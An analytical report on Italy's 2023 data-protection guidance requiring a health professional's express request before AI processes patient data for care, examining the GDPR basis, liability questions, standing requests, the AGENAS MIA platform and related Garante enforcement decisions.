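# Requiring a clinician's express request before AI is used in care, and who answers for AI-assisted diagnosis

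## The Italian guidance of 2023 and the law behind it

In October 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), recommended that AI used in a patient's care run only when a health professional expressly asks for it. The recommendation appears in the Garante's ten-point document on AI in national health services, *Decalogo per la realizzazione di servizi sanitari nazionali* (2023), which this report calls "the 2023 guidance".

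Suppose a hospital owns software that looks for nodules on chest X-rays. The hospital can set it to run automatically on every new image, so that a result is ready before any doctor opens the file, or to run only when a radiologist viewing a patient's image requests a reading. The Garante wants the software to run only on request. It also wants rules on the radiologist's liability for requesting or not requesting a reading.

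### What the Garante asked for

Point 8 of the guidance ends with eight measures for people preparing AI systems for healthcare. The seventh is the express request. In close translation, the Garante wants these people to ensure, "in the case of the pursuit of purposes of care", that AI-based data-processing services proceed "only following an express request for activation" by the health professional "and not in an automatic way".

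Purposes of care (*finalità di cura*) are the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness in the patient whose data the system processes. Inside Privacy's *Italian Garante Issues Guidance on the Use of AI*, a summary by lawyers at Covington, translates the phrase as "therapeutic purposes". That is a fair translation, but an English reader could take it to exclude diagnosis, which the Italian phrase includes. The phrase does not cover research, budget planning or the training of a new model, even when they use the same X-rays.

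The Garante's rule requires a clinician to request the AI processing before it begins. Much of the debate about medical AI concerns a later stage, the final decision, and asks who makes it and whether a person can overrule the machine. A hospital departs from the Garante's rule if its software reads an X-ray unasked, even if nobody ever looks at the result. If a radiologist requests the reading, the hospital has kept to the rule even when she copies the result into her report without thinking.

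The request must come from a *professionista sanitario*, a term that covers nurses and midwives as well as doctors. The Garante did not define "express" or give an example of a request that would or would not qualify.

In the last of the eight measures, the Garante calls for regulation of "the aspects of professional liability" that arise from the health professional's choice "to rely or not" on AI services that process her own patients' health data. The Italian *responsabilità* can mean either responsibility in general or legal liability, and the context suggests the legal meaning. The words "or not" extend the measure beyond the doctor who follows a wrong result to the doctor who never switched on the software that would have found the tumour. Inside Privacy summarises the item as regulating the practitioner's professional responsibility and omits the choice.

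Yet the choice connects the two measures. A doctor may get a result whether or not she wanted one when AI runs automatically, but when it runs only on request, she has decided whether to use it, and a patient's lawyer can later ask her why. The Garante cannot write the rules on that liability, which belong to Parliament and the courts, and it did not indicate what those rules should be.

Two other passages of the guidance bear on how freely clinicians can choose whether to use AI. The Garante says patients should be told of any obligations and responsibilities their health professionals have to use AI-based services, so it evidently thought a duty to use AI was possible. In point 10 it recalls that professionals must avoid conflicts of interest, which could arise if using or not using AI brought them incentives or administrative consequences. A hospital would create such a conflict if it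 paid doctors a bonus for each AI reading or reprimanded those who rarely asked for one.

### A recommendation without the force of statute

In the 2023 guidance, the Garante explains how it reads the law and what it would like to see, but the guidance is not itself a law. Article 2-bis of Italy's Privacy Code (Bosetti & Gatti, 2003) makes the Garante the supervisory authority for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. In that role it can issue such explanations, and it can investigate and fine organisations that break the GDPR. Italy's statute on AI, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, came two years later (Università di Pavia, *Ricerca scientifica e trattamento dei dati sanitari (anche) attraverso l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026).

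The guidance sounds more binding than it is. The Garante says developers of healthcare AI "must" (*devono*) put its eight measures in place, and it cites binding law for several of them. It ties the consultation of patients to Article 35(9) of the GDPR and the information they should receive to Articles 13 and 14. Elsewhere in the document, it cites Article 35 for the impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights that must be done before a national AI system starts operating. It cites no law for the express-request and liability rules. A hospital whose software reads every X-ray automatically therefore breaks no article that the Garante cited for the express-request rule. Ignoring the rule is still risky, because the same authority would handle a patient's complaint and could treat automatic use as a failure to build data protection into the system's design, which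 Article 25 requires.

The rule's scope is also somewhat uncertain. The document's title refers to national health services, and much of the text concerns one central system holding data on everyone the Italian health service covers. Calvara (2023), in *Cosa pensa il Garante privacy italiano dell'uso dell'Intelligenza artificiale nel settore sanitario?*, connects the document with public investment in digital health, citing the AI platform for primary care that Italy was paying for out of its recovery plan and that AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, owns. A hospital buying one program for its radiology department is a different case. Still, the sentence introducing the eight measures refers to AI systems in healthcare generally, and Inside Privacy judged the document relevant beyond national services. The wider reading seems better, though a hospital could cite the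 title to dispute it.

The guidance's pages are headed September 2023, but it was published in October, on the 10th according to Calvara and on the 12th according to Inside Privacy. The text is on the Garante's website as web document 9938038.

Early readers paid the request rule little attention. The announcement that FIMMG's *Sanità, ecco il decalogo del Garante privacy sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale* passed on to Italy's family doctors focuses on transparency, human supervision, discrimination and the impact assessment, and doesn't mention the rule. Calvara's point-by-point account omits both the request rule and the call for liability rules. The Covington lawyers did include the request rule. On 30 July 2025, the date given in Inside Privacy's *Italian Garante Adopts Statement on Health Data and AI*, the Garante warned people about uploading their X-rays and test results to generative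 AI services for a diagnosis. Carli's *The Guarantor's suggestions* reports that the Garante referred back to the 2023 guidance in that warning and stressed the need for a qualified human intermediary.

The rule is oddly placed. A reader would look for it in point 9, "human supervision", but it appears in point 8, "fairness and transparency", after measures that mostly concern what patients and the public should know (information campaigns, a published impact assessment, clear notices). In point 9, the Garante contrasts machine inference with human reasoning, which people carry out in full awareness of their responsibility, and warns against leaving decisions to machines alone. It asks for highly qualified supervision, but it wants the health professional to keep a central role in the phase when developers train the algorithm. Calvara reads the point in the same way. Point 9 therefore offers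 rather little to a doctor who has a finished result on her screen.

The Garante never gave a reason for requiring an express request. Readers have to infer one from the rest of point 8 or from the law that the Garante enforces.

### What the GDPR requires

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. For an X-ray, this is normally the hospital. If the hospital sends the image to an outside firm for an AI reading, it remains the controller as long as it formally appoints the firm as its *processor*, a body that handles data on the controller's instructions. The Garante explains in point 3 that without this appointment, the hospital is disclosing data to a third party and needs a separate legal basis. It adds that a public body becomes a controller only if the law has given it the task, even if it built the system.

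The person who makes an express request is usually not the controller, though a family doctor with her own practice can be both. In a hospital, the radiologist makes the request, but the hospital bought the software and decided whether it would wait for one. The duty to design a system that waits for a request therefore cannot sensibly rest on the person who makes the request.

The GDPR gives health data special protection. Mattace's *Random Thoughts on the Subject of Artificial Intelligence and Health Data* explains that the regulation defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health, including the care they receive, that reveal something about their state of health. This definition covers both an X-ray and an AI reading of it. The reading therefore adds new health data to the patient's file, and those data may be wrong.

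Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data, with listed exceptions. Calvara stresses that the list is exhaustive, and regards the difficulty of collecting and processing patients' data as the greatest obstacle to AI in healthcare. Two of the exceptions are relevant here.

Article 9(2)(h), the exception for care, permits processing that is necessary for preventive medicine, diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional. Under Article 9(3), a professional bound by secrecy, or someone else under a similar duty, must process the data or take responsibility for the processing. If these conditions are met, the hospital does not need the patient's consent to use the data, although it still needs consent to the treatment itself. Bird & Bird's *Alert piattaforme medico paziente indicazioni del Garante* restates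 this in discussing the Garante's 2024 document on platforms that connect patients with doctors. A decision on public screening programmes, which Certifico reproduces, applies the exception to people who are not yet ill, so long as the processing is strictly necessary for diagnosis, care or therapy.

Article 9(2)(g), the exception for substantial public interest, requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. In Italy, Article 2-sexies of the Privacy Code adds that a statute, regulation or general administrative act must specify the types of data, the permitted operations, the public interest at stake and the safeguards. The Garante based point 1 of the guidance on this exception, presumably because an agency that runs a national AI system does not itself treat patients. However, a doctor who consults the system about her patient is providing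 care, and the Garante recognises in point 3 that many users may enter one national system for different purposes and on different legal grounds. The request rule opens with the words "in the case of the pursuit of purposes of care", which distinguish the doctor's use from the others.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It would cover a program that read referral letters and removed patients from a waiting list with nobody checking. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under Article 22(4), however, such a decision may be based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under the public-interest exception, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. The exception for care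 in Article 9(2)(h) is not enough, so a hospital that relies on it has a strong legal reason to keep a clinician in the decision.

In point 1, the Garante states the rule more broadly than Article 22 does. It observes that AI processing of health data calls to mind profiling and automated decisions, and concludes that such tools are lawful for public-interest tasks only where national law expressly provides for them. Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it does not apply if a doctor actually weighs the software's output and decides for herself.

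None of these provisions requires a clinician to expressly request the use of AI. Article 9(3) requires a responsible professional, and the head of a radiology department could meet that requirement by taking responsibility for software that reads every image as it comes in. Article 22 requires human involvement in the decision, and a radiologist who carefully studies an unrequested result meets that requirement. The Garante can fairly say that its rule fits the GDPR's emphasis on professional responsibility, but it would be much harder to show that the GDPR requires the rule.

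### The Council of State's three principles

The guidance also draws on the case law of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In a series of judgments from 2019 to 2021, the court set out what public bodies that use algorithms owe to people. The first, number 2270 of 2019, concerned the software the education ministry used to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country. The Garante drew three principles for point 4 from this case law and the GDPR.

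Under the principle of knowability (*conoscibilità*), people have a right to know that an automated decision process exists and to receive enough meaningful information about its logic to understand it. A patient would therefore have a right to know that software had a part in her diagnosis and roughly how it works.

The principle of non-exclusivity forbids leaving a decision to the algorithm alone. It requires a human intervention "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" the automatic decision, and the Garante adds the English phrase "human in the loop". This is the closest the guidance comes to defining human oversight. The test is demanding, since a person who signs off results without the time or knowledge to refute them would fail it. Like Article 22, the principle concerns what happens after the machine has produced an output, regardless of who started the machine.

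The principle of non-discrimination requires controllers to choose reliable systems, reduce opacity and error, and check periodically that the systems still work. The Garante cites software that, by its account, estimated health risks for more than 200 million Americans. The software did not use race as an input, but it measured risk by average spending on a person's care. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower risk scores, and they lost access to care they needed. Requiring a doctor's express request would not have helped these patients, because the doctor would have received the same wrong score.

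Calvara notes that the principles have also entered Italian legislation, through Article 30 of the public contracts code of 2023. But they originated in public administration, where an algorithm may decide a teacher's posting outright, while most clinical AI officially has a more limited role.

### Decision support, and what the rule leaves open

Software in that role is usually called *decision support*. It gives a clinician information or a suggestion and leaves the decision to her. Prescribing programs are a familiar example. If a doctor enters ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, the program displays a warning about the risk of bleeding. She can choose another painkiller, or override the warning because she has information the program lacks.

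That warning appeared automatically when the doctor typed the name of a drug. It would be of little use if she had to ask for it, since the doctor who most needs it is the one who has forgotten the interaction. Many such warnings come from a simple table of drug pairs, which few people would call AI, so the Garante's rule may not cover them. But the example shows that software can be "decision support" without meeting the "express request" condition, because it can leave every decision to the doctor and still run on all her patients without her asking.

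The rule therefore leaves open whether a standing request counts as "express". If the head of radiology signs one instruction in January for the software to read every chest X-ray that year, a health professional has certainly requested its use, but the software will operate exactly as it would have without the request. How much the rule changes in practice depends on whether such a request is enough.

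It is also unclear whether the rule benefits patients. Having to ask may make a radiologist think about why she wants a second reading and what she will do with it. She may equally well request one out of habit, or fail to request one for a patient whose nodule she has overlooked.

When an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong, responsibility must fall on the radiologist who did or did not request the AI, the hospital that chose and set up the software, or the company that made it. The Garante recognized this problem in 2023 but left it for others to regulate.

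## What counts as an express request

The Garante did not define "express request", so a hospital that wants to follow the 2023 guidance has to define it. A reasonable definition is a health professional's deliberate act that starts AI processing for a patient's care. This is enough for easy cases, such as a radiologist who clicks "analyse" on the X-ray in front of her. Harder cases depend on who asked, for which patient, for which task, and what record the act left.

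### Four things to check about a request

It is only partly clear who may make the request. The person must be a health professional, so a hospital manager, a software supplier or the patient cannot make it. In the measure on liability that follows the request rule, the Garante refers to AI services that process the data of the professional's "own patients" (*propri pazienti*). It seems to have meant someone who takes part in the patient's care, which would include both the radiologist who reads a scan and the doctor who referred the patient.

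The Garante already enforces a limit of this kind on the *dossier sanitario*, the shared file in which a hospital gathers what it holds on a patient. Only staff who have the patient in their care may use it. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), describes a university hospital where administrative staff, occupational physicians and even staff at the guards' desks had access to these files. A doctor could open the file of someone she was not treating by giving "other reason" as her justification. Software that accepts an AI request from anyone with a log-in would have the same weakness.

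The request should also concern a particular patient. A doctor who asks a program how kidney failure changes the dose of an antibiotic has not asked it to process anyone's data, so a data protection authority has little reason to care how the program started. The rule matters if she attaches a patient's blood results. Instructions that name a kind of patient, such as "every smoker over 55 who has a chest scan", are harder to judge because the person giving them cannot know whom they will cover.

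The task matters because one program can often do several things with the same image. A chest scan shows the lungs and the heart's arteries, but a request to look for lung nodules is not obviously a request to measure calcium in those arteries.

In point 7 of the guidance, the Garante asks for measures that make it possible to check, even afterwards, what each authorised person did. Its September 2025 decision on the university hospital explains that generic log-ins prevent this because, when several people use one account, the hospital cannot attribute an action to any of them and loses control over its own staff. A proper record of an AI request would therefore include the professional's name, the time, the patient and the task, though the Garante does not ask the professional to record a reason.

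### Acts that resemble a request

The clinician's express request is separate from the patient's consent. A hospital can normally process data for care without consent, and a patient's request for an AI reading does not meet the Garante's requirement until a professional acts on it. The national programme that screens children for type 1 diabetes and coeliac disease illustrates the difference. In January 2025 the draft decree still required consent to data processing for the coeliac test, on the view that the test involved genetic data. By October the health ministry had removed the requirement at the Garante's prompting, because the tests involve no genetic data. The decree still had to specify which professionals and bodies would carry out each task.

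Some programs compute a result as soon as an image arrives but hide it until the radiologist presses a button. The Garante wants AI services to operate "only following" the request, so pressing the button comes too late to count as the request, even though it is a deliberate choice. A hospital may still have good reasons to hide the result until the radiologist has formed her own view.

Buying the software does not count as an express request either. The hospital decides, as controller, that AI will be available, but it is not considering a particular patient when it signs, even if the medical director who signs is a doctor. A hospital also could not easily excuse running the AI automatically by saying that its region chose the system. In a case about shared patient files, the Garante relied on Court of Cassation judgment number 6067 of 6 March 2025, under which a local health authority must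 use its powers as controller to protect its data, whatever the region has arranged.

### From a typed question to continuous running

Hospitals can start AI processing in several ways, which the table orders from the strictest to the loosest.

| Trigger | What starts the processing | Under the Garante's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | A doctor writes a question about her patient and sends it | Clearly allowed |
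| Order for one patient | A doctor orders an AI reading of a named patient's scan | Clearly allowed |
| Standing request | A doctor instructs once that AI be run on every patient of a certain kind | Unclear |
| Default running with an off switch | A scan arrives, and no professional has stopped the software | Clearly excluded |
| Continuous background running | New data arrive in the record, and no professional acts for that patient | Clearly excluded |

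The case for accepting standing requests rests on the phrase *richiesta di attivazione*, "request for activation", since people usually activate a service once and then keep using it. The Garante also wrote of AI "services" in the plural and did not say that each use needs its own request.

The case against counting one signature from the head of radiology as an express request is stronger than the case for it. If that signature were enough, almost any automatic installation would satisfy the rule, and the Garante's words "and not in an automatic way" would exclude very little.

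Some standing requests are less doubtful than others. A diabetes specialist might ask that software read each retinal photograph taken of her own patients. She is treating them, knows roughly who they are, and has chosen one task for a reason that applies to them all. A head of radiology who signs one request covering every patient in the department knows none of them. A court or the Garante could sensibly accept the specialist's request and reject the head of radiology's.

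An off switch does not meet the requirement, because a doctor who fails to stop a program has not expressly asked for it. The recitals of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, similarly state that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not amount to consent. By the same reasoning, an order form on which the supplier has already ticked "AI reading" is not an express request. It looks like an order for one patient, but the AI runs by default.

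Running AI continuously in the background can raise a further legal problem that a clinician's request would not solve. Some Italian regions want to use the records they hold to sort their whole population by risk of illness. In its report on 2025, the Garante repeated its position that profiling patients in this way needs an express provision of law. Its office has told regions that they must wait for a decree from the health ministry.

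### The older rule for radiation

Medicine already has a rule requiring a professional's request before a technology is used. Under the EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection (2013/59/Euratom), which Italy wrote into its own law in 2020, a CT scan needs a request from a *referrer*, often a family doctor or an emergency doctor, who gives the clinical reason. A *practitioner*, normally a radiologist, then takes clinical responsibility and must judge before the exposure whether the likely benefit to this patient justifies the radiation. The practitioner can refuse the scan or suggest an ultrasound instead.

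The referral records who asked, for which patient and for what purpose. It also involves a stated reason and a second professional who can refuse, safeguards that the Garante's rule lacks. A radiologist who wants an AI reading may simply request it from her own workstation. This lighter procedure is defensible because a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, while an AI reading of an existing image adds none.

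The directive is most useful on standing requests. It allows a radiological procedure for the early detection of disease in a person without symptoms only if the procedure is part of a health screening programme or has a specific, documented justification for that individual. A public body can therefore weigh the benefits and harms of a screening programme once for a whole group, but someone has to consider the individual when the procedure is done outside a programme. The Garante could have made the same distinction for AI, and a hospital that wants a principled reading of "express" could reasonably adopt it.

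A referral for a scan is not in itself an express request for an AI reading, though a hospital might argue that it is. The referrer asked for a scan and a radiologist's report, and she may not know that the hospital owns the software. The referral does count as an express request if the form names the AI reading and she chooses it.

### Five test cases

Many emergency departments use software that checks head scans for signs of a stroke and alerts the specialists. The hospital typically sets the scanner to send the software every scan of a given type. The emergency doctor asked for the scan, perhaps because she suspected a stroke, but did not ask for AI. This is default running, or a standing request if a senior doctor ordered the arrangement. The hospital could satisfy the rule fairly easily by adding an unticked box, "AI stroke reading", to the form on which the doctor orders the scan.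 The software would still start as soon as the images were ready, but it would not run for patients whom nobody had suspected of having a stroke, who may need it most.

Some hospitals run software that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through the night from pulse, temperature and laboratory results. A nurse who deliberately enters one patient's temperature changes that patient's score, but she isn't asking for a prediction. The definition of an express request therefore needs to require that the professional intend to start the AI processing.

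The hospital could instead let a doctor order sepsis monitoring when she admits a patient, as she might order hourly blood pressure readings. A single request would start a long series of calculations, all for a named patient and a named task. The Garante's wording seems to allow this, since every update comes after the request. The order should have an end date, because a doctor who requests monitoring for a feverish patient on Monday may no longer want it two weeks later.

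The rule applies to AI reading in breast screening, because purposes of care include prevention, but it fits badly. In some programmes, AI sorts the mammograms by risk before any radiologist opens them, so that one person reads the low-risk images and two read the others. Under the rule, a clinician would have to request the AI reading of each woman's images before looking at them. The clinician could tick a box a few hundred times a day, but would rarely know of a reason to say yes for one woman and no for the next.

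The choice of trigger matters most for screening programmes, where only a standing request is suitable. The Garante's wording is least clear on standing requests, and radiation law is the most useful guide to them. The health ministry could also write AI into the decree that sets up a screening programme, as it wrote the roles of laboratories and paediatricians into the decree on children's diabetes and coeliac disease.

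Suppose a man has an abdominal scan for kidney stones, and the software reports a collapsed vertebra that nobody was looking for. If the software examines the spine on every scan, it is running automatically. If the radiologist asked it to look for stones and it also reported the vertebra, there was a request, but for a different task. The better view is that each task needs to be part of what she asked for, which a supplier can arrange by listing the tasks on the request screen. A radiologist, by contrast, is supposed to look at the whole image whatever the referral mentions. Once the software has reported the vertebra, the request rule does not cover what she should do about it.

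AI image reconstruction shows that a literal reading of the rule covers too much. A CT scanner records raw measurements, which a computer turns into a picture. Newer scanners can use a neural network for this step to remove noise, which allows a lower dose of radiation. The network runs before anyone has seen an image, but it processes a patient's health data for purposes of care, so the rule, read literally, applies to it.

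The requirement may also be met by accident. Radiographers are health professionals in Italy, and a radiographer who selects a scanning protocol has deliberately chosen the reconstruction that comes with it, perhaps without thinking of it as AI. Leaving reconstruction outside the rule would be more sensible, because it offers no diagnosis that a doctor could accept or reject, and medical device law already deals with whether the images are faithful. But the Garante's text contains no such exception.

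### MIA, where the doctor's question is the request

MIA, the AGENAS platform for primary care, should be the clearest test of the rule because it is the kind of national system the Garante was writing about. Italy's recovery plan set aside €50 million for it. The timetable comes from *AI* (Delfrate, 2025), a set of slides by the AGENAS official in charge of carrying out the contract. AGENAS awarded the contract on 30 June 2025 and signed it on 30 September. It planned to spend the last quarter of 2025 on design, run a trial with 1,500 professionals during 2026, and begin full operation in early 2027. The number of users would then rise to 3,000 in the first year, 7,500 in the second and 15,000 in the third.

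The platform initially offers doctors information for making a basic diagnosis and choosing a course of treatment, for monitoring patients with chronic diseases, and for prevention and health promotion. It uses retrieval-augmented generation. A doctor writes a question, and the software searches a *knowledge base*, a collection of documents that experts have checked and ranked by strength of evidence. It passes the relevant passages to a large language model, which uses them to write an answer.

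*Una piattaforma di Intelligenza Artificiale a supporto dell'assistenza primaria* (Broccolo, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), a study from Bocconi University in Milan, analyses the tender specification. The knowledge base must include national clinical guidelines, ministry documents and local care pathways. For every session, the platform must document its sources and show them to the user.

In this design, the doctor's question is itself an express request, because the software has nothing to answer without one. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Umbria*, a September 2026 news agency report based on a statement from the region, compares MIA to an advanced search engine. The comparison fits how MIA is triggered but understates its output, since MIA can also suggest possible diagnoses, tests and initial treatments.

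However, MIA hardly tests the rule because it was not meant to handle patients' data. Delfrate's slides state that the current scenario does not involve processing patients' personal data. The specification describes four levels (0 to 3), and Broccolo and colleagues found that AGENAS planned to activate only level 0, in which MIA consults the knowledge base without access to patient records. They attribute this limit to agreements with the Garante.

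The Garante's own annual report records that in 2025 it continued its discussions with the health ministry and AGENAS about the platform, following the 2023 guidance, but does not mention an agreement or repeat the express-request rule. It also notes that although AGENAS has the statutory task of running the platform, the rules needed to carry out that provision did not yet appear to have been adopted. According to Delfrate, AGENAS must issue its own measure specifying the platform's services, the types of data, the operations and the security arrangements. Del Corona, Giubilei and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale, sanità digitale ed esigenze di regolazione*, add that ministerial decrees on AGENAS's wider role in digital health were still awaited in December 2025.

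The 2026 pilots do not suggest that this has changed. In July, Corriere Romagna's *Emilia-Romagna, intelligenza artificiale a supporto delle decisioni dei medici* (2026) reported a trial for 134 doctors in Emilia-Romagna. Umbria 24's *Sanità, in Umbria la sperimentazione della piattaforma di intelligenza artificiale 'Mia'* (2026) reported that about 60 family doctors in Umbria attended the first training session on 16 September, where they worked through practical cases and tried a speech-to-text function.

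Piacenza, a city in Emilia-Romagna, will not start its 18-month trial with eight family doctors until January 2027. Libertà's *L'intelligenza artificiale entra in ambulatorio* (2026) reported in October that the platform will not receive data identifying patients. The restriction on patients' data therefore still holds there, even though at least part of the trial will run well into the period AGENAS had set aside for full operation. This suggests, but does not prove, that AGENAS had not yet adopted its measure.

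"No identifying data" is also a weaker promise than "no personal data". If a doctor types that her patient is a 43-year-old beekeeper with haemophilia who has had two days of chest pain, she has given no name, but in a small town the description may fit one man. Under the GDPR, the data are personal if someone could identify him by means reasonably likely to be used. Whether AGENAS could do so depends partly on what it can learn from the doctor's account and location. Speech-to-text increases the risk, because people say names aloud without noticing. Whether the function takes dictation from the doctor or transcribes the visit would matter a great deal. In July 2025 the Garante found that a family doctor's systematic recordings of consultations were not necessary for care, and fined the doctor.

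If MIA works as intended, it does not receive patients' identities, so it cannot log which patient a request was about. It can log that a certain doctor asked about chest pain at 10.14 and which guidelines the platform used. A patient who later wanted to know whether MIA had a part in his diagnosis would have to rely on the doctor's own notes.

The higher levels of the specification would be a harder test of the request rule. At those levels, MIA would connect to patients' electronic records, apply machine learning to individual cases and finally learn from the whole population. The rule clearly covers the first two uses, but it would not govern the last, which would be research rather than care.

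Broccolo and colleagues say the platform's functions include early detection of the risk that a chronic patient will get worse. With access to records, the obvious way to do this would be to check every chronic patient regularly and alert the doctor, who would not have requested the check. The 21 family doctors they interviewed also wanted MIA inside the software they already use, not on a separate portal. This would save time, but it would make it easy for a supplier to send a query whenever a doctor opened a patient's file.

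Managers may want a say in when AI is requested. Broccolo and colleagues surveyed 24 public health organisations in June 2025. Roughly a fifth wanted to help set the criteria for activating the system, such as which patients to use it on, a choice that the Garante gives to the health professional. A third favoured paying doctors for using the platform, and half favoured assessing prescribing by adherence to it. The Garante had warned against such incentives in point 10 of the guidance. A doctor paid for each request would still make it deliberately and have it properly recorded, but MIA's logs would not show whether she made it for the patient's sake.

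AGENAS could address much of this in the measure it has to issue. The measure must list the platform's services and operations, so AGENAS could state for each one whether a doctor has to request it, and whether one request covers a single answer or a year of monitoring.

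## Why a regulator would make AI wait for a request

The Garante's 2023 guidance gives no reason for the express-request rule, so the case for it has to come from the Garante's decisions in other matters, the GDPR and legal commentary on both. Of the four arguments for the rule, the ones based on necessity and profiling have real support in the Garante's decisions. The other two, based on professional judgement and attribution, rest on remarks elsewhere in the guidance and are more of a guess at what the Garante had in mind.

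### Care has to need the processing

The argument from necessity starts from the condition that the GDPR attaches to the use of health data for care.

1. A hospital that relies on the exception for care may process a patient's data only as far as care requires.
2. Whether a patient's care requires an AI reading depends on her condition, which the clinician treating her knows best.
3. AI should therefore process her data only after that clinician asks for it.

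The Garante interprets "necessary" strictly. In *I trattamenti di dati personali per finalità di cura*, a set of slides from the Garante's health and research department, Cecamore (2025) asks whether purposes of care include processing that merely assists treatment, and describes cases in which the authority refused to interpret those purposes broadly. In one, a doctor emailed a patient's report, including the diagnosis, to the company that was to supply the patient's breathing machine, supposedly to help him get it. In September 2023 the Garante found that the email was not essential to his care, because he already had the company's name and planned to contact it himself. A court in Prato, dealing with a transfer of this kind, was willing to assume that the company needed some data to set the machine up quickly, but did not accept that it needed the whole report with the patient's identity.

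By this standard, processing can be useful to a patient's treatment without being necessary for it. But the doctor in that case gave data to an outsider, which a hospital running AI on its own computers does not do. Article 25(2) of the GDPR fits better. It requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the data that each purpose needs. A default is what a system does when nobody intervenes, so software that stays off until a clinician asks for it applies this duty almost literally. In point 2 of the guidance, the Garante insists that processing be proportionate by default, but does not connect this with the request rule.

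The Garante has also punished the opposite arrangement. According to its annual report for 2022, a health authority removed the privacy filters from its shared patient files for all services provided between March 2020 and May 2022, believing this would make patients easier to manage during the pandemic. The change opened the files of everyone the authority served, including people who had refused to have one, and a health worker repeatedly looked up a colleague's file. The Garante fined the authority, noting that the change covered every patient and service when the emergency concerned people with Covid-19.

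Screening is the obvious problem for the argument from necessity. It counts as care, and no one can know which women in a breast-screening programme need a closer look until a person or an AI system has examined all the images. A sepsis alert is valuable because it can come before any clinician suspects sepsis. Sdanganelli (2025) describes predictive methods that combine medical records with social and demographic data to find the risk profiles and health needs of large groups. These methods need data on people who turn out to be healthy, and no clinician could say in advance whom to leave out.

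The Garante accepts that some preventive work has to address a whole group. In February 2026 it considered health authorities that want to text patients about public screening programmes, using phone numbers the patients gave during earlier treatment. In the decision, which Certifico reproduces, the Garante is concerned that several people may share a phone, so a text could reveal to a relative that the patient has been treated before. It weighed the public interest against patients' rights for the programmes as a whole, rather than treating each text as a separate clinical question.

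A defender of the request rule can reply that necessity also applies to groups, as radiation law already accepts for screening programmes. This is a good reply, but it means dropping the individual request for organised screening. It also leaves unclear whether the sepsis alert would be allowed, because the alert isn't part of a public programme but the patients are already in the hospital's care. Nurses already record their pulse and temperature, so if a sepsis score is accurate, it is hard to see what privacy a patient gains when the hospital doesn't calculate it.

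### Sorting a population is a separate purpose

The argument from profiling is stronger here because it concerns why the hospital processes the data rather than how much data it uses. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, for example by predicting their health.

1. Sorting a whole population by predicted risk is profiling.
2. Profiling everyone is a purpose of its own, separate from the care of any one patient, and needs its own legal basis.
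3. AI that runs automatically on every patient amounts to such profiling, or can easily turn into it, while AI that a clinician requests for her own patient remains part of that patient's care.
4. When the purpose is care, AI should therefore wait for a request.

The Garante defended the first two premises in its best-known decisions on health algorithms. On 24 January 2023 it announced that it had fined three health bodies in Friuli Venezia Giulia, in north-east Italy, €55,000 each. MLex's *Three Italian healthcare providers receive GDPR fines* (2023) identifies them as the bodies for western Friuli, central Friuli and the Giuliano Isontina area around Trieste and Gorizia. Each is a health authority that runs hospitals and local services for everyone in its territory, though English-language accounts usually call them hospitals. The distinction matters because many of the people whose data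 they used were not in hospital and had not asked for any treatment.

The three authorities had run algorithms over their own databases to sort people by their risk of complications if they caught Covid-19, so that suitable tests and treatments could be identified in good time. Kristof Van Quathem, a lawyer at Covington, reports that the authorities also used the results to give patients a priority class on waiting lists, a detail missing from the Garante's own summary. The investigation began when a doctor reported the practice, according to *Data protection enforcement in the healthcare* (2023), a review of such cases by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo.

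The authorities argued that predictive medicine was part of ordinary healthcare and so fell under the exception for care in Article 9(2)(h). The argument was reasonable, since the article names preventive medicine, and finding people with weak lungs before a virus reaches them is prevention in the everyday sense. The region had asked for the sorting, but the Garante answered that a controller must judge for itself whether such a request is lawful, even when the request specifies how to do the work.

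The Garante held that predicting whether a patient may develop an illness is "additional and autonomous" to the data processing strictly needed for ordinary care and prevention. In the passage Van Quathem translates, it concluded that the authorities could make such predictions only with each patient's specific, informed consent. In its annual report for 2022, however, the Garante wrote that a health service may profile its users only if a legal provision meets the conditions of Article 2-sexies of the Privacy Code, and that no such provision existed.

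These two versions can both be right, since a body that cannot rely on the exception for care may turn to consent or to the exception for substantial public interest. A law would let an authority score everybody, while consent would let it score only the people who agreed and miss everyone who never answered the letter, probably including some of the frailest. The Garante's later statements all concern the law.

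The authorities had also failed to tell people about the sorting and had not carried out an impact assessment. The Garante said the emergency legislation did not excuse the missing assessment, and it ordered the authorities to delete the results. Enforcement Tracker's *Azienda Universitaria Friuli Centrale*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, dates the decision on central Friuli to 15 December 2022 and records that the large number of people affected counted against the authority. Because there were so many failings, the decisions are weak evidence of how the Garante would treat a hospital whose only fault was to run AI automatically. They are also administrative decisions, which a court can set aside.

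In earlier decisions, in February 2022, the Garante reprimanded seven regions and the province of Bolzano for using algorithms to process health data on their entire populations. They had done so at the health ministry's request and had sent it only aggregate figures. The data carried codes instead of names, which helps explain why the Garante did not impose fines. Nobody's treatment depended on the outcome, but the Garante still found the processing unlawful because the law gave the task to the ministry alone. Its objection, like the request rule, therefore doesn't depend on a harmful or mistaken score.

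The Garante has held this view since an opinion of 5 March 2020. A decree-law of May that year supplied part of the missing legal basis by allowing the health ministry to process data held by the health service to develop methods for predicting what care the population will need. The details depend on the decree the regions are still waiting for, which the ministry must first submit to the Garante for an opinion. Until the decree is issued, according to the Garante's report on 2025, the ministry may only classify chronic diseases to build its models, without directly identifying anyone. Even the finished decree might not help a region that wants to warn family doctors about particular patients, because the law refers to the needs of the population.

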